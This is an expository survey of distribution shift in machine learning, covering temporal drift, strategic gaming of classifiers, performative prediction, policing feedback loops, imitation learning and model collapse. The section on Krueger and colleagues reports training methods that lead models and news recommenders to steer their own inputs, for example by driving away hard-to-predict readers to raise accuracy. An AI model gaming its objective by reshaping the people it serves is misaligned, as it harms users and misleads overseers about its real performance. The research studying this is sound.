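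Scientific vocabulary changes less than hairstyles and clothes. When networks sorted scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject areas, most lost only about 3 points of AUC (on a scale of 100). All of them used a language model already trained on a large body of text, which may have included much of the later vocabulary. Accuracy can also decline slowly in everyday use. *LAVA* (2024) describes a system that predicts how long virtual machines in a data centre will run. Its accuracy stayed stable for several months, though the engineers retrain it about once a month to keep it high.

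### One pandemic and eight prediction tasks

Sudden changes don't affect every model equally, even within one company's records. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight tasks from a supply-chain data set, such as predicting an order's payment terms or the plant that will supply it. The training data ended before February 2020, when COVID-19 was starting to spread worldwide. The validation data covered February to July 2020, and the test data came later.

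Lee used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer sets a threshold using cases the model hasn't trained on, so that the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time. The share of cases in which it does is called coverage. The 90% guarantee comes from the ranking argument and requires exchangeability.

The table gives average coverage over 50 models per task, which differed only in their random seeds. The fourth column shows the fall in coverage in a pre-pandemic comparison, with training data from 2018, validation data from the first half of 2019 and test data from the second half. The last column shows test accuracy minus validation accuracy. Lee labels this difference a drop, but a plus sign means accuracy rose.

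| Predicted field | Validation coverage (%) | Test coverage (%) | Fall before COVID-19 (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5 | 21.8 | 0.5 | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 83.6 | 12.4 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2 | 72.7 | 1.5 | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95.0 | 83.7 | 0.6 | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92.0 | 81.4 | 1.8 | −8.7 |
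| Delivery terms (order) | 95.5 | 87.0 | 1.2 | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Coverage fell by 77 points for payment terms and by 0.1 points for sales offices, while accuracy rose in six of the eight tasks. Lee explains that coverage depends on whether the model's probabilities still behave as they did when the threshold was set, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, if the threshold is 0.95 and a model gives its first guess a probability of 0.98, Lee's scoring rule can leave that guess out of the set even if it is right. In the three tasks where coverage fell most, the models became more confident on the test data.

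To predict shipping conditions and sales groups, the models relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any of these numbers appeared in both the training and test data. Each number identifies one transaction, so what the models learned from it couldn't apply to new transactions. The best predictor of the sales office was the sales organization, and many organizations appeared in both periods. New document numbers can't fully explain the drop in coverage, though, because they also appeared in 2019, when coverage barely fell.

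The learning method also made a large difference. With another program of the same general type, the fall was 1.1 points instead of 71.6 for shipping conditions, but 61.8 points instead of 18.5 for shipping points. The mean coverage of the 50 shipping-point models, 72.7%, can mislead, because a minority of failures pulled it down. Half of the models had coverage of about 90% or more.

It's also unclear how much of this was due to the pandemic. The validation data came from the pandemic's first months, so the comparison is between an early stage of it and a later one. The pre-pandemic comparison used a shorter training period, and anything else that changed in the business during 2020 would have affected the results too.

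### Student models in later school years

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* tested models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The data came from an online learning platform over five school years, 2019–20 to 2023–24. Because some years had far more data than others, the researchers drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year. They trained a model on each sample, then tested it on the other nine samples from the same year and on one sample from each later year.

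The most accurate model at first was a neural network with 12.4 million parameters that identified individual exercises. Its AUC fell by about 0.17 over four years, while the AUC of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a much older method with about 2,000 parameters, fell by only about 0.03. (The study's discussion gives a minimum loss of 0.05 for every model, which conflicts with the 0.03 figure.) The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results. The network's line starts at 0.921 and falls by 0.049 a year, and the older method's line starts at 0.842 and falls by 0.010 a year, so they cross after about two years.

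Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a network with 734,000 parameters got worse more slowly than one with 263,000. The researchers suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a network use connections between answers a student gave far apart in time. Those connections may depend on the order in which a school teaches its topics that year.

Only one pair of years is four years apart, so the figures for the oldest models all come from training in 2019–20, when the pandemic closed schools. The students changed as well, with their number falling from 228,207 to 50,896 and the share of correct answers from 73% to 66%. The study shows that the models got worse but can't separate a change in how students learn from a change in who used the platform.

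### Whether breaks can be foreseen

Economists have long experience of forecasts that fail because a relationship changes, which they call a structural break. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who have studied such failures since the 1990s, argue that the most damaging breaks are shifts in the average level around which a series moves. Suppose a series tends to return to 100, and each month it closes half of the gap on average. The right forecast is

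next value = 100 + 0.5 × (latest value − 100)

If the average level falls to 80 and the series settles there, the model keeps forecasting a partial recovery, to about 90, so its forecasts stay 10 too high on average. If the average stays at 100 but the series starts returning to it faster, the forecasts become less precise but are still right on average.

A forecaster can protect against a shift in the average by predicting that the next value will equal the latest one. In this example, doing so makes the mean squared error a third larger as long as there is no break, but once the series has settled at 80, the forecasts are right on average again. Neither method predicts the break itself. In the month when the level falls, both forecast about 100 and are about 10 too high.

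Machine-learning researchers have had a similar experience. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked whether the way a model's parameters have changed so far can be used to predict the parameters it will need next. They started with a series of models, each trained on a later period than the one before. Some methods averaged past models, and another continued the latest trend:

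predicted parameters = latest parameters + α × (latest parameters − previous parameters)

The number α sets how far to continue the trend. The tasks included modelling and summarizing news, sorting academic papers and classifying land use from satellite images. No method consistently did better than using the latest model. The best value of α was sometimes negative, which means going back towards the older model would have worked better than continuing the trend. Madaan and colleagues conclude that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future "can be arbitrarily different".

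Predicting a break therefore requires information from outside the series. Sometimes this is easy to get, because governments announce tax changes in advance and the date of Christmas is known. An auditor with access to a Ponzi scheme's accounts could work out that it must fail, but not in which month, since that depends on when new recruits run out and investors lose patience.

It may be easier to tell which models a break would harm. Lee used only data from before the test period to measure how much each model relied on its most important input. Across 16 tasks, including eight from outside the supply chain, models that build decision trees in sequence tended to lose more coverage when they relied more on that input, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On the eight supply-chain tasks, the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, which build their trees independently, and 0.43 for a neural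 network, and neither was statistically significant.

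## How can a tool's decisions change the data it meets next?

New taxes, seasons and pandemics change the data whether or not anyone has deployed a model, but a model's own decisions can change the data too. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and applicants in sneakers tend to default. The lender starts approving everyone in Oxfords and refusing everyone in sneakers. Customers notice and soon all wear Oxfords, but they are no more likely to repay than before.

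Suppose half the applicants originally wore Oxfords and half wore sneakers, and 10% of the Oxford wearers defaulted, compared with 30% of the sneaker wearers. Once everyone wears Oxfords, 20% of Oxford wearers default, so both p(x) and p(y given x) have changed. A test on held-out loans would have confirmed the 10% rate, because shoes did predict repayment until the lender acted on them.

A tool's decisions can change its later data in four ways:

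- People adapt to the rule, as the shoe buyers do.
- The prediction changes the outcome, so that it makes itself come true or stops itself from coming true.
- The decision determines which outcomes anyone records. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.
- A system that acts makes a mistake, which takes it into situations that its training data didn't cover.

### People adapt to the rule

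*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a goal.

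The problem can be modeled as a game in which the school publishes its rule and each family then decides whether to pay to change its input. Acceptance is worth 1 to the family and rejection −1, so it will pay anything less than 2 to get in. The school wants its decisions to be right about the families as they were before they bought anything.

If a book costs 0.05, a family will buy up to 39 books to get in, but not 40. If the school wants families with at least 100 books and sets the bar at 100, every family that starts with 61 or more gets in. If it sets the bar at 139, a family with 100 books will buy enough to reach it and a family with 99 won't, so the school accepts exactly the families it wants. But every family that starts with 100 to 138 books has to buy some that it has no use for. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, warns that rules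 designed for perfectly rational applicants put a heavier burden of this kind on people than rules based on any of a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do for books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works. They tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but simulated how the spammers would respond. They assumed that spammers lose revenue when they change a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. The method beat a standard support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

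Many organisations keep their rules secret to prevent people from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because secrets leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions it produces.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) distinguishes manipulative responses to a tool, such as cosmetic changes to a CV, from those that make a person better qualified. Someone who pays off debts to raise their credit score, for example, may become a safer borrower. In that case p(x) changes but p(y given x) can stay the same, so the shift is much less harmful than the one in the shoe example.

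Economists met the same problem when they used statistics to choose policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. Take an economy in which, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical historical record, people always expected 2% inflation, and unemployment was 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. A model fitted to that record predicts that a permanent rise to 6% inflation will cut unemployment to 3%. But if a government acts on the prediction, people will come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment will return to 5%.

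Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model how people make decisions, and strategic classification does the same. Both can mispredict behavior because real people may not know the rule or respond to it rationally. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from what the rational model predicts.

### Job applicants and AI

People can adapt even to a rule that nobody has told them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied how people behave when they know an AI tool is involved in assessing them. The researchers' summary for the American Association for Physician Leadership describes 12 laboratory and field studies with more than 13,000 participants. Candidates who thought AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down empathy, creativity and intuition.

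People presented themselves as more analytical when they knew AI was assessing them because they believed that AI values analysis most, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025). PsyPost (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers asked participants to imagine an AI that was good at understanding emotions. In a mathematical simulation, more than a quarter of the people who met a strict analytical cutoff under AI assessment would have missed it under a human assessor. A company that trains a screening model on interviews conducted by people may therefore get different answers from similar candidates once they know about the model.

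In the school example, the price of books limited how far families would go. The effort of writing similarly limited job applicants, but large language models have removed almost all of it. Employers on Freelancer.com get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so a letter tailored to the job used to be a useful sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that employers on the site would pay more for applicants with tailored letters before these models arrived, but not afterwards.

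In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI cover-letter tool introduced on the same site. Access to the tool made letters more tailored and raised applicants' chances of a callback. Letters improved most for people who had previously written the worst ones, which makes good writing weaker evidence of skill. *Labor market signals* (2026) also concludes that language models make cover letters less informative, but it finds no increase in interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standardized passages that matter less to recruiters.

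The cover-letter studies examine a change in the applicants' tools, not in the employers' rule. They show how quickly p(y given x) can change when adapting becomes easy. A model trained on older letters would have the same problem as a recruiter.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economics and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same effect on digital platforms. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

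In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a customer who seems likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then appear to confirm its judgement.

A prediction can look wrong because it led people to prevent the predicted outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, fewer people fall ill than predicted, although the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without them.

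The training data may also depend on earlier decisions that the new model is about to change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) recalls a well-known medical case in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients because they had received more aggressive care. A hospital that gave them less care because of the low prediction would remove the treatment that had kept their risk low.

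### Outcomes that nobody records

A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and this gap matters even more when the bank retrains its model on the results of its own decisions. Suppose a lender makes 20 trial loans in a new district, where the true default rate is 10%, and stops lending there if four or more borrowers default. This happens by chance 13% of the time. The lender then gets no more data from the district, so its estimate stays at 20% or more. If the first loans had gone unusually well, the lender would have made more loans and later results would have corrected the estimate, so the errors that last are the ones that overstate risk.

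In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues mainly study software that decides where to send police. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, and the software uses those discoveries to decide on the next patrols. They point out that hiring and parole have the same structure, since employers learn only about the people they hired and parole boards only about the prisoners they released.

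An urn of red and black balls can model one officer patrolling two areas, one red and one black. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the model's estimate of the red area's share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the model never learns this. With one ball of each colour at the start, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share would stay near 60%. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, at 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the second area's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. Under their standard, which is patrols in proportion to crime, it should get 52%.

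If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we ignore random variation, the second area's share takes roughly 800 years of daily patrols to reach two-thirds. The share grows much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software gives less weight to old records, as real systems do.

Residents' crime reports reduce the effect, because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the second area ends up with 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

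The rest of their evidence comes from simulations based on past drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of actual drug use from a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which combined health-survey data with a synthetic population. The busiest area in the records had 609 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day. The next busiest had 379 recorded incidents and an estimated 2.82 a day. If patrols had been split between the two areas in proportion to drug use, the busiest would have received 56.7% of them. In the simulated urn, which used only discovered crimes and gradually dropped old ones, the busiest area ended up with all the patrols.

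The researchers also simulated a year of patrols with a version of PredPol, a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other cities. Its recommendations varied widely between runs and didn't settle on the correct shares. The simulations show what the algorithm could do in Oakland under these assumptions, not what any police force did.

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the crime records before they reach the program, so the program itself doesn't have to change. If police visit one area 90% of the time and the other 10%, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. When crime rates are equal, the remaining records are equal too, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations with this filter, the results were still noisy but varied around the correct shares. The correction may fail if officers discover a larger share of the crime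 in one area than in the other.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A system that drives a car partly determines what its camera will show next. In imitation learning, a developer trains such a system to copy an expert's actions, using a record of the expert's driving, and tests it on held-out data from the same record. But a good driver rarely ends up with two wheels off the road, so neither the training nor the test data show how to get back.

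If mistakes had no lasting effect, a system that errs with probability ε at each step would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But when one mistake leads to others, the expected number can grow as fast as T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this result, which Ross and Bagnell had shown earlier.

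To see where the square comes from, take the extreme case in which the system never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step is a mistake too. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and on average it leaves half the journey's steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore about T × ε × T/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, a journey of 100 steps has 4.9 mistakes on average and one of 200 steps has 18.8, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if mistakes had no lasting effect. The test on the expert's record would show 99.9% accuracy in all four cases.

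More of the same data doesn't help. Ross and colleagues trained a system to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Training it on extra laps by a human expert didn't improve it, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes.

Their remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first model on the expert's choices.
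2. The model drives, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new model.
4. The developer repeats the second and third steps and keeps the model that does best in validation.

With DAgger, the training data include situations that the model's own mistakes produce. In a kart-racing game, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a system trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Systems trained with DAgger learned to get free.

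The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words, where a model used each letter it recognised to help identify the next. Ordinary training, which always supplied the correct previous letter, gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. DAgger had less to correct because only a small part of each input depended on the model's earlier answers.

Under DAgger's guarantee, the extra penalty grows as uTε, where u is the largest penalty a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is roughly proportional to T. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the growth is again proportional to T². Here ε is the error in the situations that the models themselves reach, which may be harder than the expert's. The method requires an expert who can label those situations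 and a setting where an unfinished model can be allowed to reach them, which is easier to arrange in a video game than on a public road.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. If the model's own decisions caused the shift, the new model's decisions will change the data again, so repeated retraining may never produce a model that fits the data it meets.

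A prediction can still be right even if it changes the outcome it predicts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose the share of drivers who use a bridge is 80% minus 0.6 times the share that a traffic service predicts. If the service predicts 20%, 68% of drivers use the bridge, but if it predicts 50%, 50% do. A correct forecast must exist because a continuous curve can't get from one side of the line "outcome equals forecast" to the other without crossing it.

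Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The same model is assumed always to produce the same distribution, which leaves out cases where history matters, such as the police urn. Two definitions follow:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
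- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the other model itself would produce.

Suppose a model publishes a single number θ as its forecast, and the average outcome is then 10 + 0.5θ. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast for any set of outcomes is their average. A first forecast of 0 produces an average of 10, so the retrained model forecasts 10. That forecast raises the average to 15, which becomes the next forecast, followed by 17.5 and 18.75. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, where the forecast is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

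If we replace 0.5 with 1.2, the forecasts are 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing without limit. There is still a stable forecast, −50, but each retraining multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.2.

The general condition for retraining to converge uses three numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in θ. (This is a different ε from the error rate in imitation learning.) Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The second, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The third, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as θ changes. If the slope also varies smoothly with θ, retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

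ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds for 0.5 but not for 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions doesn't hold.

Sometimes no stable model exists. For example, people might fill a beach whenever it is forecast to be less than half full, and stay away otherwise. A model that starts by predicting an empty beach will predict a full one after retraining, then an empty one after the next retraining, and so on indefinitely.

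A newer result needs no conditions on how the data respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any "no-regret" algorithm converges to performative stability. Such an algorithm keeps updating its model so that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, the same property that DAgger's guarantee uses. No single forecast is stable in the beach example, so the algorithm can only settle on a mixture, such as equal numbers of forecasts just above and just below one half.

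*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates these results to language models retrained on generated text, where many tools can affect one another's data.

### Why a stable model may not be the best one

In the forecasting example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, provided that θ doesn't affect the variance of the outcomes. The expected loss is then that constant variance plus (10 + 0.5θ − θ)², which is smallest when θ is 20.

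Perdomo and colleagues give a case where they differ, in which a prediction influences the toss of a biased coin. The same arithmetic works for a video site that predicts whether people will click on a clip. For football fans, the true chance of a click is 70% when the site predicts 50%, and it rises 2 points for every 10 points added to the prediction, because the site displays the clip more prominently. For everyone else, the true chance is 30% when the site predicts 50%, and it falls 2 points for every 10 points taken off the prediction.

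The stable prediction for fans is 75%, which makes the true chance of a click 75%. The optimal prediction is 83.3%, which raises the true chance only to 76.7%. The optimal model is less accurate about the chance of a click but has a lower squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because clicks are easier to predict when they are closer to certain.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing the loss. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving people to a distribution with a lower loss. In the video example, switching from 75% to 83.3% would raise the error by 0.007 if people stayed the same, but the change in their behaviour lowers it by 0.011.

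A developer can't find the optimal model from the current data alone, because those data don't show what people would do under another model. At a stable point, a developer looking only at the current data would see no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Their survey also links steering to market power. A traffic service with millions of users can change traffic much more than a small competitor can. In a simple economic model, having just two firms offer identical services removes the power to steer.

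The result of a test also depends on whose behaviour it measures. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an app's existing users from everyone who might use it. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so data from the users make the model look better than it is. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with data on job-training programmes. It also finds that the more a model changes the world, the harder it is to learn about the world from the resulting data.

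### When easier users raise the score

Steering can happen without a developer intending it, and Krueger and colleagues studied whether a training method can favour it by accident. They call a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning helps a driver avoid the crash it predicted. But a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

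In the first experiment, a model predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no randomness at the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but makes the next step easier to predict.

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, and models trained this way stayed close to 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models at once. At intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A model that has made its own task easier scores better at the next comparison, so the method tends to copy it. With large populations, the models often learned the false prediction, even though the performance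 measure had not changed.

In the second experiment, a model played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The training was supposed to count only the current reward, so the model should have learned to defect. With population-based training, however, models often learned to cooperate. The same happened without any population in three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. Because the model usually repeats its last move, cooperation tends to coincide with the high rewards that earlier cooperation produced.

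For a more realistic case, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with several types of reader and article. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic. Readers became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders in each population.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. At the same accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

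The simulation was built so that recommendations would change readers, and readers also changed under ordinary training. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase such a shift, but not that any real news site has done this. In some of the smaller tests, the researchers reduced the problem by moving each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another model received the benefit of its actions. This remedy didn't work well in the news simulation.

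## What happens when many automated tools share an environment?

If a traffic service fills a road by recommending it, its operators can trace the jam to the service's own forecast. But when thousands of programs write, read and trade in the same place, the data can shift even though no single program changed much. For example, language models learn from text on the web, and people now use those models to write part of it.

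### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes model collapse, which can happen when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. The models gradually lose information about the original distribution, starting with its rare cases.

A bell curve, or Gaussian, is enough to show it. The curve has two parameters, its mean and its variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean.

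1. Draw 100 values from the real population.
2. Fit a Gaussian to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the sample as probable as possible, uses the sample's average as the mean and the average squared distance from it as the variance.
3. Discard the data, draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, and fit again.

The estimated variance tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. With n samples, the expected estimate is 1 − 1/n times the variance of the curve that produced them, so

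expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. The mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous estimate and nothing corrects the accumulated error.

Statisticians often remove the bias in the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and Shumailov and colleagues use that version in their theorem. The expected variance then stays the same from generation to generation, yet they prove that the variance in any one run still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the changes multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.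 With 100 samples per generation, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original.

Model collapse is slow when each generation learns from a large sample. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that a Gaussian takes roughly n generations to collapse when each generation is fitted to n samples. They also study a simple model of vocabulary, in which each generation measures how often every word occurs in a text, then draws words at those rates to write a new text of the same length. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original has a 37% chance of being absent from the next text and an 84% chance of disappearing by the tenth. A word that occurs ten times has only an 18% chance of disappearing by the tenth. Once a word disappears, its estimated probability is zero and it can't come back, so the vocabulary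 can only shrink.

These losses come from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error that remain even with unlimited data. A model may be unable to represent the distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and training may not find the best fit.

### The same process in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the real text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of one) as if 34 tokens were equally likely.

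The researchers then split the real text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial data set, which was as large as the original. They repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs. Without any real data after the start, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. In another version, the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every generation, and perplexity worsened only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not account for all of the difference.

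Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about churches but muddled the facts. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original setting.

The experiment used a small model and a search method that favours highly probable text and so tends to leave out rare wording even in one generation. Its harsher version also threw away all the real data, which a developer has no obvious reason to do.

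### Keeping the real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. After the first model, each was trained on data that included stories generated by the one before. The error on held-out stories rose when the new stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the original stories and all those generated since. A larger training set didn't explain the result, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

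They explain the difference with a series of linear models. When data accumulate, the newest batch at generation i is only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds about 1/i² as much error as the first batch's. The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, the error due to noise is 100 times that of the first model if new data replace old, but only about 1.6 times if the data accumulate.

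Damage can still occur when the error has a limit. In the same study, models that generate faces got slowly worse even when the data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

The later disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. A model whose error levels off would avoid the first kind of collapse but could still show the second.

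The type of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on a suitable mix of synthetic and natural text can help, but that textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns of model collapse. An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training an eight-billion-parameter model on accumulated synthetic data can strengthen its strong skills and further weaken its weak ones.

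Most of these experiments follow one line of models that learn from their own output. But the web mixes the output of many companies' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of training on that mix.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Recent estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, partly because they cover different sets of pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled from all of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that includes pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026)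 and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimate the share among new pages.

| Study | Pages | Share written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
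| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The first five figures include text that people edited with AI, while Graphite counts articles that are mainly AI-generated.

All four studies rely on detectors, which are also models subject to distribution shift. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human-written text in benchmark collections. On web pages archived before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

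Detectors also miss AI text. If a detector's error rates are known, a simple correction is

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

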